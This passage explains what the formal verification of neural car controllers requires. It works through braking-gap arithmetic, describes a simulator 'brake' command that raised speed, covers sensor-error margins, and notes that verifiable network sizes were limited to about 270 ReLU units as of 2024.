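*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses a stricter model, in which the car in front may brake at any time, possibly harder than the car behind can. Suppose the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the rear car at 5. From 30 metres per second, the front car stops in 56.25 metres and the rear car in 90. If the rear car coasts for half a second first, it travels another 15 metres, so it needs a gap of more than 48.75 metres. Even this model fails if the road is wet and the brakes are weaker than it assumes.

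The actions in the model also have to match those of the real machine. The same study found that the "brake" command in the original simulator setup didn't always slow the car down. It lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, so if a car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, the target would drop to 15 and the car would still speed up. A proof about braking would not have applied to that car. The team retrained its network with commands that control acceleration directly.

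The sensors must also be accurate, or the envelope must allow for their errors. If the car in the first example may be 1 metre closer than its sensor indicates, and closing 1 metre per second faster, it needs 18.6 metres to coast safely instead of 15. Allowing for errors is harder for the TurtleBot because its network receives laser readings, while an envelope describes positions and speeds. An engineer would also have to model how every reading changes as the robot moves.

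Finally, the network has to be small enough to verify. As of 2024, the largest networks Teuber and colleagues had checked were the aircraft networks, with 270 ReLU units each. Earlier methods for proving safety over unlimited time had handled only about 30 units in similar settings. The number of inputs also matters, because the computation needed for Mosaic's exact test grows faster than exponentially with it in the worst case.
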